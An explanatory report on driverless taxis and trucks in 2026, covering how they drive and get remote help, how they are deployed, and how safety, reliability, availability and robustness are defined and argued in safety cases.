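# Safety and Robust Performance in Autonomous Vehicles, and Why Deployment Needs Both

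## How driverless vehicles operate and what deployment means

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself for at least part of a journey. The term covers everything from private cars whose owners must keep watching the road to driverless taxis and trucks, which carry passengers or freight on public roads with no one aboard who could take the wheel. After more than a decade of trials, driverless vehicles are a paid service in parts of the United States, where Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi fleet and Aurora Innovation hauls freight by truck. These vehicles can fail by hurting someone or by not getting their passengers or freight to the destination.

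An automated driving system is usually defined as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole moment-to-moment task of driving "on a sustained basis". That task includes steering, braking and watching the road, but not choosing the destination. The definition comes from J3016, a vocabulary maintained by the standards body SAE International. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes J3016 at length.

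### One trip, step by step

When a passenger orders a driverless taxi, dispatch software assigns a car and plots a route. Once the car moves off, its computers repeat the same cycle many times a second.

The cycle begins with perception. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) scan the surroundings. Software matches this data against a detailed map to locate the car within its lane, then identifies nearby objects and estimates the size, speed and type of each. It then predicts where each moving object may go over the next few seconds, usually as several alternatives, each with a probability. For example, a cyclist coming up behind a parked van may wait or swing out into the lane.

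Planning turns those forecasts into a path. The planner generates many candidate paths and speeds, discards those that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule, and scores the rest for risk, progress and comfort. If the cyclist is likely enough to swing out, a path on which the car slows and leaves room scores best. The weight the planner gives to unlikely futures determines how cautious and how slow the ride is. In the last step, acting, controllers convert the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle starts again with fresh sensor data. Some developers replace much of this chain with one large neural network that runs from sensor data to driving path. Brettin and colleagues point out that such a network must still contain the same capabilities implicitly.

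A driverless car might come to a construction site where cones close its lane and a worker waves traffic across the centre line. Engineers call rare situations like this edge cases. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* (August 2023), the cognitive scientist Marcus argued that nobody could ever list them all, and that machine-learning software copes best with situations that resemble its training data. The problem has persisted through three years of growth. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep running into situations they have "no script to handle".

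When the planner finds no acceptable path, the car slows or stops and sends a request to a person at an operations centre. This person provides remote assistance, which means giving the car information, advice or permission so that it can continue the trip. For example, the assistant might confirm that a lane is closed or use a mouse to place waypoints for the car to follow. The onboard system still steers and brakes. In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person steers, accelerates and brakes in real time, and the car needs no automated driving system.

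Driverless vehicles routinely request remote help. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, using data published by the state's Public Utilities Commission. That is about 4 for every 100 rides, or one for roughly every 200 miles driven. Marcus objected in 2023 that no truly self-driving car yet existed, because every one had either a safety driver aboard or a remote monitor who could step in. Remote staff still assist the cars, but whether that rules out the word "driverless" is mostly an argument about labels. A stranded passenger will care more about how often the car needs help and what happens when remote staff cannot provide it.

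Remote operators may be unable to help because the radio link fails. Brettin and colleagues use a construction site as their example. The car reaches the site, calls a remote operator, follows the operator's guidance through the cones and then carries on alone. If the link fades halfway through, the automated driving system is on a stretch of road that its designers never meant it to handle, and the operator can no longer control the car properly, so neither can reliably bring it to a good stop. They propose that a vehicle should use remote guidance only where it could still stop itself acceptably after losing the link. Marcus describes a precedent from August 2023, when about ten cars lost contact with their control centre and stalled in the middle of a busy street.

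If advice does not arrive or does not resolve the problem, the system ends the trip with a minimal risk manoeuvre, which aims to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. J3016 defines that condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. At best, the vehicle pulls over to the kerb or onto a hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. SAE uses a separate term, failure mitigation, for cases such as a vehicle too badly broken down to do more than halt in its lane. The risk is minimal only in relative terms, since a car that stops in the wrong place can be a danger.

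When a driverless vehicle needs on-site support, it waits for a person to come and drive it by hand, repair it or have it towed. A remote assistant can answer in seconds, but a technician has to travel through traffic, and the passenger has usually found another ride by the time the technician arrives.

### Where the system may drive, and who takes over

Every developer limits the conditions in which its system is designed to drive. These conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, weather, speeds and hours. In practice, a map of the service area defines much of the domain. Waymo said in October 2026 that its Las Vegas service area was 24 square miles. Operators also shrink the area they serve when something goes wrong. Waymo took its cars off freeways in the spring of 2026 and, according to Hubbard, began gradually returning them at the end of July, more than two months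 later.

Speed belongs in the definition because braking distance equals the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. A vehicle that slows by 3 metres per second each second needs about 30 metres to stop from 30 miles an hour and about 140 metres from 65, not counting any delay in reacting. At the higher speed, its sensors must therefore detect a stopped car or a tyre in the road much farther ahead. This is part of why driverless taxis were late to start using motorways, which human drivers find easy and dull, and why heavy trucks are harder still to automate. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, lists long stopping distances among the causes of a decade of failed trucking ventures.

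An automated driving system must fall back when a fault affects its driving or when it leaves its operational design domain, as when snow starts to fall on a car designed for dry roads. SAE's levels of automation, numbered 0 to 5, differ mainly in who must respond. At Level 2, the car can steer and hold its speed, but a person supervises constantly and remains the driver. At Level 3, the system drives, and a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system must reach a minimal risk condition without help from anyone on board. Waymo's taxis and Aurora's driverless trucks operate at this level. Level 5 would remove the limits of the operational design domain, but no service offers it.

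Removing the human driver makes gaps in the software more disruptive. A confusing junction that a driver would handle in a few seconds instead leads to a call for help, a stop, or a wait for a technician. Drivers also do many small jobs that definitions of driving leave out. For example, US rules require a trucker whose vehicle has broken down to set out flares or other warning devices behind it, and Paxton considers the problem of doing this with nobody in the cab a major obstacle to Aurora's rollout.

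### From safety driver to paying passenger

Companies remove the driver in stages. In testing with a safety driver, a trained employee sits behind the wheel and corrects the system when it makes a mistake. In driverless testing, the driver's seat is empty, and any riders are normally the company's own staff. In paid service, members of the public can ride, often by invitation at first and later without a waiting list.

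Waymo went through the later stages in San Diego in about three months. On 8 July 2026 it announced that it would soon start driving there, and in Denver, Las Vegas and Tampa, "without a human specialist behind the wheel", at first for employees only. At the start of September it began admitting members of the public who had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). On 14 October it opened San Diego to anyone with the app. Houston took longer. The service began there in February and carried more than 100,000 people from its interest list before opening to everyone on 20 August.

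A company can be at several stages of deployment at once, because the stage depends on the vehicle and the roads. In July, Waymo was driving its new Hyundai IONIQ 5 cars with a specialist on board while its older models carried paying passengers with nobody in front. In August, anyone in Dallas could hail a driverless Waymo on city streets, but the company was still preparing driverless tests on the freeways. It called those tests the last step before offering freeway routes to riders. Permits are similarly specific, and the rules differ from state to state.

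### Who runs driverless services in December 2026

Press counts of Waymo's cities differ partly because reporters count different stages of deployment. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, gave 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September, the day Denver, San Diego and Tampa began admitting riders. Compton gave 14 a day later. Fourteen looks right, since the table of Bloomberg estimates that Herger reproduces lists eleven older areas besides the three new ones. The Star had reported 15 US cities in mid-August, which fits only if it included places where the cars did not yet carry the public. On 30 October, Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 from Waymo's own map. The new one was Las Vegas, where Waymo was carrying riders by 21 October but had not yet opened to everyone. All fifteen are in the United States, although the company has announced plans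 for London, Tokyo and several other cities abroad.

DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, puts Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 vehicles in October. Bloomberg's estimates by city, mostly lower bounds, add up to at least 3,600, which is consistent with that figure. They include more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, also cites a reported goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would have meant doubling the fleet in ten weeks.

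Ridership grew quickly, but the growth seems to have slowed. Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February. Oh reported in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that the figure had reached 500,000 by spring, up from 50,000 in May 2024. The investment research firm Sacra still put it at "more than 500,000" on 4 November, which may only repeat the spring announcement. The California data are firmer. Hubbard uses them to estimate about 357,000 rides a week in that state in September, a record but only about 8 per cent above the April peak. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) had put the company on a path to one million rides a week by the end of 2026, but the latest public figures are nearer to half of that.

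Other American driverless taxi operators are much smaller. Earlier in 2026, InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported that Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, was running pilots in Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla's service was then confined to Austin, and only a limited number of its cars ran without a safety person. In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis.

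Driverless trucks are years behind driverless taxis in experience. Paxton reports that Aurora had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026 on ten driverless routes across the southern states. By the end of that month, Waymo's taxis had covered more than 270 million driverless miles, according to the company, or about 600 times as many. Any statistical claim about driverless trucks therefore rests on far less evidence than one about taxis.

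Aurora plans to operate on a larger scale than it has so far. It is targeting 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's second-quarter results. The same report describes a memorandum of understanding under which the carrier Hirschbach Motor Lines would add 500 Aurora trucks to its fleet in 2027 and 2028. Roush, which fits the equipment, aimed to be producing trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Kodiak, a competitor, built its business off the highway, hauling sand for oil and gas drilling with about 35 trucks in 2025. By October 2026 its founder was talking about prioritizing highway uses, FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported.

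A regulator, city or freight customer considering any of these services needs to find out whether it harms people and whether it does its job.

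## Safety as the absence of unreasonable risk

Any vehicle in traffic can hit someone, so no driverless service can be free of risk. ISO 26262, an international standard for the electronics and software of road vehicles, therefore defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". Under the standard, risk is the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts".

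*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) divides the probability of harm into how often a vehicle behaves dangerously, how often it does so where it could hurt someone, and how often nobody averts the result. Suppose that a car overlooks a pedestrian at the kerb once in 10,000 encounters, that the pedestrian is stepping into the road in one of every 100 such cases, and that late braking or a quick jump back prevents a collision nine times out of ten. The car then hits someone once in ten million encounters. A fleet of 4,000 such cars, each passing 500 pedestrians a day, would hit someone about every five days. Designers could reduce the risk by improving detection or, because severity depends heavily on speed, by making the car slow down near crowds.

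No calculation can determine which risks are unreasonable, and the law is not always clear either. Nolte and colleagues point to a German ordinance under which officials must revoke a permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Read literally, that rule would ban every vehicle on the road. Elsewhere, the ordinance compares an automated vehicle's danger with the ordinary risk of local traffic. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 avoids this contradiction by requiring an "acceptably safe standard", at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

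### What the standards cover

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a brake controller that freezes. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that the standard implicitly assumes a vehicle is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. That assumption was workable when a human driver could make up for the designers' oversights. The standard also rates each hazard partly by how easily the people involved could control it, and it is unclear how to score this when there is no human driver.

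A driverless car can also be dangerous when nothing has broken. If the training data contained too few people in yellow clothing, the software may fail to recognise a construction worker in a yellow jacket. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards like this, which arise from gaps in the specification or from the limits of sensors and software. Koopman and Widen describe a crash that probably involved such a hazard. An automated taxi was following a long bus with a pivot in the middle. Its software tracked the front half of the bus but disregarded the back half, and the taxi drove into it.

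Under UL 4600, a standard written specifically for autonomous vehicles, the developer must write a safety case, a structured argument that the whole system is acceptably safe. Unlike the ISO standards, UL 4600 also covers damage to property, animals and the environment as well as injuries to people, and it addresses the vehicle's total risk instead of only one hazard at a time. But the developer has considerable freedom to decide what "safe" means in the safety case.

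### Three tests of "safe enough"

None of these standards sets a numerical threshold for unreasonable risk. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists several rules of thumb from other industries, including the principle that operators should reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For automated driving, most of the debate is about three tests: whether the vehicles do less harm overall than human drivers, whether any identified hazard poses an unreasonable risk, and whether the vehicles meet constraints that the people affected helped to set.

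The net-harm test is called positive risk balance. Its best-known version comes from a German government ethics commission, which wrote in 2017 that licensing automated vehicles is unjustifiable unless they are expected to do less harm than human driving. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, so if automated vehicles replaced all human drivers and were only 10 per cent safer, about 4,000 fewer people would die each year. Supporters of the test argue that anyone who delays such vehicles in the hope of something better is responsible for those deaths. Some people would even accept extra deaths now in return for faster progress and fewer deaths later. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object that this puts today's road users at greater risk for a benefit that may never come.

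The net-harm test relies on the phrase "better than a human driver", which means little until someone specifies the human, the car and the road. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the state's turnpike, so a comparison that ignores where the cars drive could create or hide a very large difference. The age of the cars also matters. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet with a death rate 10 per cent below average, entirely because all its cars have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer driver makes these cars more dangerous, but the brakes reduce the risk by more than the computer driver adds. They call this a risk subsidy. Statisticians can correct for much of it by comparing like with like, and Koopman grants in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that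 the industry has made progress there. Better data will not settle whether to count drunk drivers in the human average, because that is a policy choice.

The hazard-by-hazard test avoids the comparison with an average. Engineers list the ways the vehicle could hurt someone, assess each one, and keep working until none poses an unreasonable risk. This method is valuable because it can start before anyone has been hurt and identifies specific things to fix. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), works similarly when it orders recalls. One recall concerned a driving automation system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. According to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA has not historically weighed a vehicle's net safety record in these decisions, so a manufacturer cannot excuse a known defect by pointing to lives saved elsewhere.

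A fleet can pass the hazard-by-hazard test and still drive badly. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The cars miss subtle warnings and rely too much on quick reactions, but engineers can't find a specific defect to fix. More people die than before. Many small hazards can also add up. If a vehicle had a thousand unrelated weaknesses, each of which killed one person in ten billion miles, hardly anyone would notice any one of them. Together they would kill one person every ten million miles, about seven times the average American rate of one death per 74 million miles that Koopman and Widen cite.

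This objection bears on recalls and hazard lists more than on the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk", which can also cover total risk. Waymo uses it that way. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Waymo's Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) call the choice between overall statistics and judgements about single events a false one, and use both. The first global rules for driverless vehicles, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, also use both. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and match or exceed a competent human driver. Proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* page would let manufacturers make the human comparison in several ways, with no single approach presumed better. The approval regulation, No. 185, is not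 yet in force. A United Nations notice (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object, and blocking the regulation would take objections from more than a fifth of the parties.

Koopman and Widen think that both tests miss some problems that people reasonably regard as safety problems. By August 2023, the San Francisco fire department had reported 74 incidents in which driverless taxis interfered with its work. Nobody had definitively shown that any of these incidents injured a person, and many of the cars had stopped to avoid a crash. Koopman and Widen therefore define a system as acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. These constraints are limits that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system. They also extend "loss" to include harm to society, such as a delay to a fire engine.

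Under this definition, a vehicle must do no more harm than human drivers and have no unresolved safety defects. Koopman's essay adds several more constraints. The vehicle should drive as defensively as a competent professional, obey traffic laws except where a reasonable person would not, and do nothing that could make a human driver lose their licence. It should not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group. Companies should follow the industry's safety standards, and their services should not raise total transport deaths by drawing people away from safer buses and trains. Each constraint has a threshold, and doing very well on one cannot make up for failing another.

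Separate constraints are attractive because a single score needs exchange rates that nobody can justify. Someone would have to decide how many red lights a car may run for each passenger's life it saves, or how many injured cyclists equal one dead driver. Separate constraints also prevent a large group's gains from outweighing a small group's losses.

Nolte and colleagues reply that the new definitions are partly unnecessary, because established definitions of risk can already include harms other than injury. More seriously, every constraint works as a veto, so much depends on who sets the constraints. A group that only wanted fewer cars could ask for a threshold that no fleet would ever meet. Koopman limits this danger by tying most of his thresholds to human performance instead of perfection, but he does not say who should decide when stakeholders disagree. He also tends to move between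 claiming that the public will reject a certain pattern of deaths and claiming that the pattern is unsafe. The first claim may well be true without proving the second, since a change that makes people safer can still outrage them.

### A fleet that halves deaths but endangers pedestrians

In Koopman and Widen's hardest hypothetical case, total road deaths fall by half but pedestrian deaths double. In the United States, where 7,522 pedestrians died in 2022, total deaths would fall from about 40,000 a year to about 20,000, and about 15,000 of those killed would be pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else would fall from roughly 32,500 to 5,000.

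By the net-harm test, this is a great success. Its defenders can also point out that the average person's risk of dying on the road has halved, since most people both walk and ride. But that average does not describe people who rarely ride. A child who walks to school, or an adult who cannot afford the taxis, takes on most of the extra danger and gets little of the protection.

The result of the hazard-by-hazard test depends on why the pedestrians are dying. If the cars are slow to detect people in dark clothing, regulators can order the manufacturer to fix that defect. If the deaths come from thousands of unrelated situations, each hazard may look tolerable and the fleet may pass. European Union law defines unreasonable risk by the "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users, compared with a competently and carefully driven vehicle. The word "overall" seems to allow gains for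 passengers to offset losses for pedestrians, but the law does not clearly settle the matter.

Koopman's constraints rule out the fleet because it raises the risk to an identifiable group. A European Commission ethics report took the same position in 2020. But if the only alternative were today's traffic, keeping the fleet off the road would result in 20,000 more deaths a year. Koopman accepts that meeting the other constraints may at first mean saving somewhat fewer lives. In practice, an operator would usually have other options, such as keeping the cars on motorways, where few people walk, or making them drive more slowly in town until engineers had solved the problem. The constraint against shifting risk is a convincing reason to take such steps, but a much less convincing reason to ban a fleet that saves thousands of lives and that nobody knows how to improve.

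A group's share of deaths can also rise without any risk being transferred to it. If pedestrian deaths fell slightly to 7,000 while all other deaths fell to 13,000, pedestrians' share would rise from 19 to 35 per cent, even though fewer of them would die. A fair test for risk transfer has to compare a group's own risk before and after.

A citywide total can hide a concentration of risk in one neighbourhood. Of the 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. Koopman and Widen find this concerning, but they also note that the district is one of the busiest places for emergency calls in the country. If about 15 per cent of the city's calls came from there, 11 incidents would be the expected number. The figure is a good reason to look for a concentration of risk, but it does not establish one.

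### How a safety case works

A developer has to turn whichever test it adopts into an argument that others can check. The top-level claim of the safety case in Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) is "Our Self-Driving Vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads." No experiment could prove that directly, so Aurora divides it into five narrower claims: that the vehicles are proficient in ordinary driving, fail-safe when something breaks, continuously improving, resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and trustworthy.

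The claim that a truck is fail-safe shows how the argument connects to the evidence. Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* (2022) uses the example of a failed sensor. The company can argue that a trained operator in the cab will take control and stop the truck, but if the cab is empty, it has to show that the truck can respond safely by itself. Engineers might divide that claim further into claims that the truck detects the failure, can still sense enough of the road to slow down, and finds an acceptable place to stop.

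Each of these is narrow enough to test. For the first, the evidence could include a specification of how quickly the truck must detect a failed sensor, a plan for testing this, and the results of trials in which engineers disabled sensors one by one. Aurora calls this product evidence. It also asks for process evidence, such as an internal audit confirming that the engineers followed their own procedures. If the trials show that the truck detects the failure too late, the claim about detection fails, and the claims above it lose their support until someone fixes the problem.

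The claims also depend on how the company uses the vehicle. One low-level claim in Aurora's framework is that only qualified operators have access to the keys, but this claim no longer matters once there are no operators. Aurora therefore plans separate safety cases for different vehicles, uses and operational design domains. Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* reports that, according to Aurora, the safety case for its first driverless route, from Dallas to Houston, was 99 per cent complete at the end of January 2025. The company had promised not to launch until it finished the rest. The percentage measures progress through the argument rather than the truck's safety, since the last 1 per cent could contain the hardest claim.

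The obvious weakness of a safety case is that the company writes the argument and chooses the evidence. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) cite the concern that safety cases encourage confirmation bias as one reason for publishing Waymo's methods. Gatik, which automates short freight routes, hired an outside auditor to check its safety case. An auditor can find a missing test or a weak inference. But if the company has defined "acceptably safe" as less total harm than human drivers, even a flawless safety case could support a fleet that doubles pedestrian deaths, as long as it reduces other harm by more.

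### Where completed trips fit in

Under ISO 26262, only physical harm to people counts as harm. By that definition, a taxi that never leaves the depot is perfectly safe. A taxi that abandons every third trip halfway, leaving the passenger unhurt and in a suitable place, may be just as safe as one that completes every trip. This holds under both the net-harm test and the hazard-by-hazard test, because an abandoned trip affects the result only if it could injure someone.

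Koopman and Widen's definition is broader. It covers a stopped car that delays a fire engine, because the delay causes a loss to other people, and it might also cover a stranded passenger. Yet Koopman's essay lists passenger comfort, service for people with limited mobility, and profit separately, as things a company needs for practical success. Waymo checks the expected rate of improper stops and strandings before it releases new software, but as part of deciding whether the release is safe.

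Nolte and colleagues would include mobility in the definition of safety. They warn that making a vehicle overly cautious reduces its usefulness, and they propose to treat harm as damage to anything that stakeholders value, including the ability to get around. This would force developers to be open about how much usefulness they give up for caution. But a taxi that arrives an hour late would also count as slightly unsafe, which makes it harder to describe a service that hurts nobody but serves its passengers poorly.

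## Robust performance as doing the job across conditions

A driverless service performs robustly if it completes the intended trips at a predictable rate, across the promised range of conditions, without human rescue. Engineers split that ability into several properties, and a passenger may miss a flight through a failure in any of them. The car may break down on the way (reliability), the company may have suspended service that morning (availability), the software may be unable to handle an unfamiliar kind of roadworks (robustness), or the airport may lie outside the service area (breadth of the operational design domain). Each of these failures has a different remedy.

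### Reliability and availability

Reliability is the probability that a system does its specified job for a given time or distance. If failures occur independently and at a steady average rate, the probability of driving a distance d without one is

R(d) = exp(−d / m),

where m is the mean distance between failures. The formula comes from dividing the trip into many short steps, each with the same tiny chance of failure, and multiplying together the chances of getting through them all.

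The longer the trip, the less likely a vehicle is to complete it. Suppose a vehicle averages 1,000 miles between failures that end a trip. As a taxi, it would complete 99.5 per cent of five-mile rides. As a truck on the roughly 240-mile run from Dallas to Houston, it would complete only 79 per cent. To complete 99 per cent of those runs, it would have to average about 24,000 miles between failures. Under this formula, only 37 per cent of vehicles reach the mean distance without failing, though the mean is easily misread as a distance that most vehicles reach.

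Real failures tend to cluster. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 disengagements, events in which a test vehicle left autonomous mode, from the California records of four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. Their model let each company's rate per mile change steadily over time but otherwise treated the events as independent. Independent events would produce a scatter of about 1 on their scale. The figure was 1.1 for Cruise and Zoox, 2.0 for Waymo and 3.0 for Pony AI. A storm or a faulty software update could cause such clustering. On such a day, a fleet's chance of completing a trip may be far below its yearly average.

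Pan and colleagues also argue that a reliability claim is valid only with a clear definition of failure, a stated set of operating conditions and documented evidence. The definition of failure alone can change the measured reliability. Waymo's rate in California is one stop for remote assistance per 200 miles. If every such stop counts as a failure, a five-mile ride has a 97.5 per cent chance of finishing without one. If only stops that need on-site support count, the chance is higher. Both definitions are reasonable, but the reliability figures of two companies that use different ones are not comparable.

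Availability is the share of the time in which service is wanted that the system can provide it:

A = uptime / demanded time.

If a freight customer wants trucks on a route for 140 hours a week and bad weather rules out 21 of those hours, availability is 85 per cent. Waymo withdrew from freeways for more than two months in 2026, so freeway trips were available for at most about 83 per cent of the year, even if the cars completed every freeway trip they began.

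Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, describe reliability as "continuity of correct service" and availability as "readiness for correct service". They also distinguish an outage, which a failure causes, from a shutdown, which someone in authority orders. The distinction matters to an engineer looking for a fault, but either event leaves a passenger without a car. An operator that left deliberate shutdowns out of the demanded time could report nearly perfect availability even while it kept its cars in the depot.

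Availability also depends on how quickly a stopped vehicle returns to work. A car that fails every 50 hours and recovers in 15 minutes is available 99.5 per cent of the time. A car that fails every 500 hours is ten times as reliable, measured by time between failures, but if each repair takes two days, it is available only 91 per cent of the time.

### Robustness and the breadth of the domain

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions differ from those the system was built or trained for. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses one simple measure for software, which divides the success rate under altered conditions by the ordinary success rate and caps the result at 1. A taxi that completes 98 per cent of trips on dry roads and 88 per cent in rain scores 0.90. A taxi that completes only 60 per cent in both conditions scores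 1, so the ratio means little without the success rate itself.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) draws the lesson from autonomous driving that developers need many mechanisms working together throughout the system and its development, because neither the choice of model nor more data is enough to make a system reliable in rare situations.

One such mechanism is to restrict where and when the system drives. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda et al., 2019) describes operational design domains as a way to split the enormous variety of conditions into a countable number of cases. An unusual arrangement of orange cones on a city street within a taxi's domain tests its robustness, whereas a ride request in a blizzard tests only the breadth of the domain if the company has never promised to drive in snow.

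If the taxi struggles in rain, the company can remove rain from the domain, so that trips the taxi would have abandoned are counted as refused instead. Suppose 100 people ask for a ride and 80 of the requests fall within the domain. If the service is available for 95 per cent of those and completes 99 per cent of the trips it starts, about 75 people reach their destinations, but the company could truthfully advertise a completion rate of 99 per cent.

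### What a vehicle can still do after a fault

Engineers have used the terms "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" inconsistently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) sorts systems by whether a fault is present, whether the system can stay in a safe state, and whether and how well it still does its job. A safe state is one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk.

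| Regime after a fault | Safe state? | What the system can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Its whole job, at least as well as the specification requires | A backup computer takes over and every trip continues as normal |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Its job, but below the specified performance | A sensor fault rules out motorways, but the car still serves city streets |
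| Fail-safe | Yes | Nothing, apart from staying safe | The car pulls over and ends its trip |
| Fail-unsafe | No | Irrelevant to the classification | The car loses its brakes in traffic |

Stolte and colleagues apply the scheme to a driverless vehicle with an emergency stop function called Safe Halt, which a German research project developed. The vehicle's main driving software continually plans a path for the trip and an emergency path, with a maximum speed for each point, that ends in a minimal risk condition. Safe Halt monitors the emergency path with a separate obstacle detection system and adjusts the speed to avoid collisions. A selector monitors the health of the subsystems and switches to the emergency path if the main software can no longer drive safely. Safe Halt does not have to find a stopping place because the main software has already planned one. The vehicle as a whole can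 therefore remain fail-safe even if its main software is fail-unsafe.

One way to measure a vehicle's performance after a fault is by the number of missions it can still carry out and the quality of each, which could include journey time and comfort. Suppose a taxi serves 1,000 routes. If a fault leaves all 1,000 available at the usual quality, the taxi is fail-operational. If the fault rules out 150 motorway routes or makes other routes slower, it is fail-degraded. If no route remains and the taxi stops safely, it is fail-safe.

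These counts are more informative than the labels, because a taxi that loses one route and a taxi that loses 999 are both classed as fail-degraded. An operator would also want to weight the routes by demand, since losing the airport route could affect more trips than losing a hundred routes on quiet streets.

A regime applies to a particular combination of faults, so the same taxi might be fail-operational with one broken camera and fail-safe with two. A company that calls a whole vehicle fail-operational is therefore claiming to have dealt with every relevant combination, and Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that knowing them all would be difficult.

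The taxonomy has two other limits that matter for driverless services. Like ISO 26262, it deals only with faults, so it does not cover a taxi that stops because it cannot interpret a construction site. Counting the remaining missions would still describe that taxi's condition well. The example also assumes that the minimal risk condition is a safe state, and Stolte and colleagues note that proving this for a given operational design domain needs further research.

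### Why an average hides unreliability

An average success rate does not show whether failures are spread thinly across all tasks or concentrated in a few. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference clearly. It tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions.

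The models answered every question six times. For each question, Kelly and colleagues calculated the probability that four answers drawn at random from the six would all be right. If one of the six is wrong, this probability is one third, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude the wrong answer. The researchers then multiplied the results for the four versions to get the probability that all 16 answers would be right.

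The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 per cent when all 16 answers had to be right. Small differences between models also grew on this stricter test, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 29.4 percentage points, compared with 6.6 on single tries. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time.

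The 86 per cent can't be worked out from the single-try scores, because different patterns of error can produce the same average. If every answer had an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61 per cent of the time. If all the errors fell in the same 3 per cent of families, it would get all 16 right for the other 97 per cent.

The scores are a poor guide to how often these models fail in everyday use, because the researchers selected questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The scores also don't show that people are more consistent. Human raters got 91 per cent of the final set's original questions right, but each rater answered a question only once. The same arithmetic applies to driverless vehicles, but the error rates do not, because the vehicles use different software.

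If a taxi service completes 98 per cent of its trips and failures strike at random, a commuter who takes 40 rides a month has only a 45 per cent chance of a month without a failed trip. But if all the failures come from one apartment block with a confusing entrance, most commuters never have a problem and the residents of that block always do. The operator can correct the entrance on its map or stop offering the block as a destination. Random failures are harder to fix and passengers cannot plan around them, so robust performance requires a predictable completion rate as well as a high one.

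### Where robustness belongs

Machine-learning researchers often list robustness as part of AI safety because they worry that a system will do something harmful when it meets data unlike its training data. This worry is reasonable for software that has to recognise pedestrians. Engineers more often group robustness with reliability and treat safety as a separate property. Jenihhin and colleagues write that "a reliable system can be unsafe while a safe system can be unreliable."

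The US standards agency, NIST, largely follows engineers in separating robustness from safety. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) places robustness under "valid and reliable" and has a separate heading for safety, which it defines as not endangering life, health, property or the environment. But it adds that a robust system should also minimise potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting.

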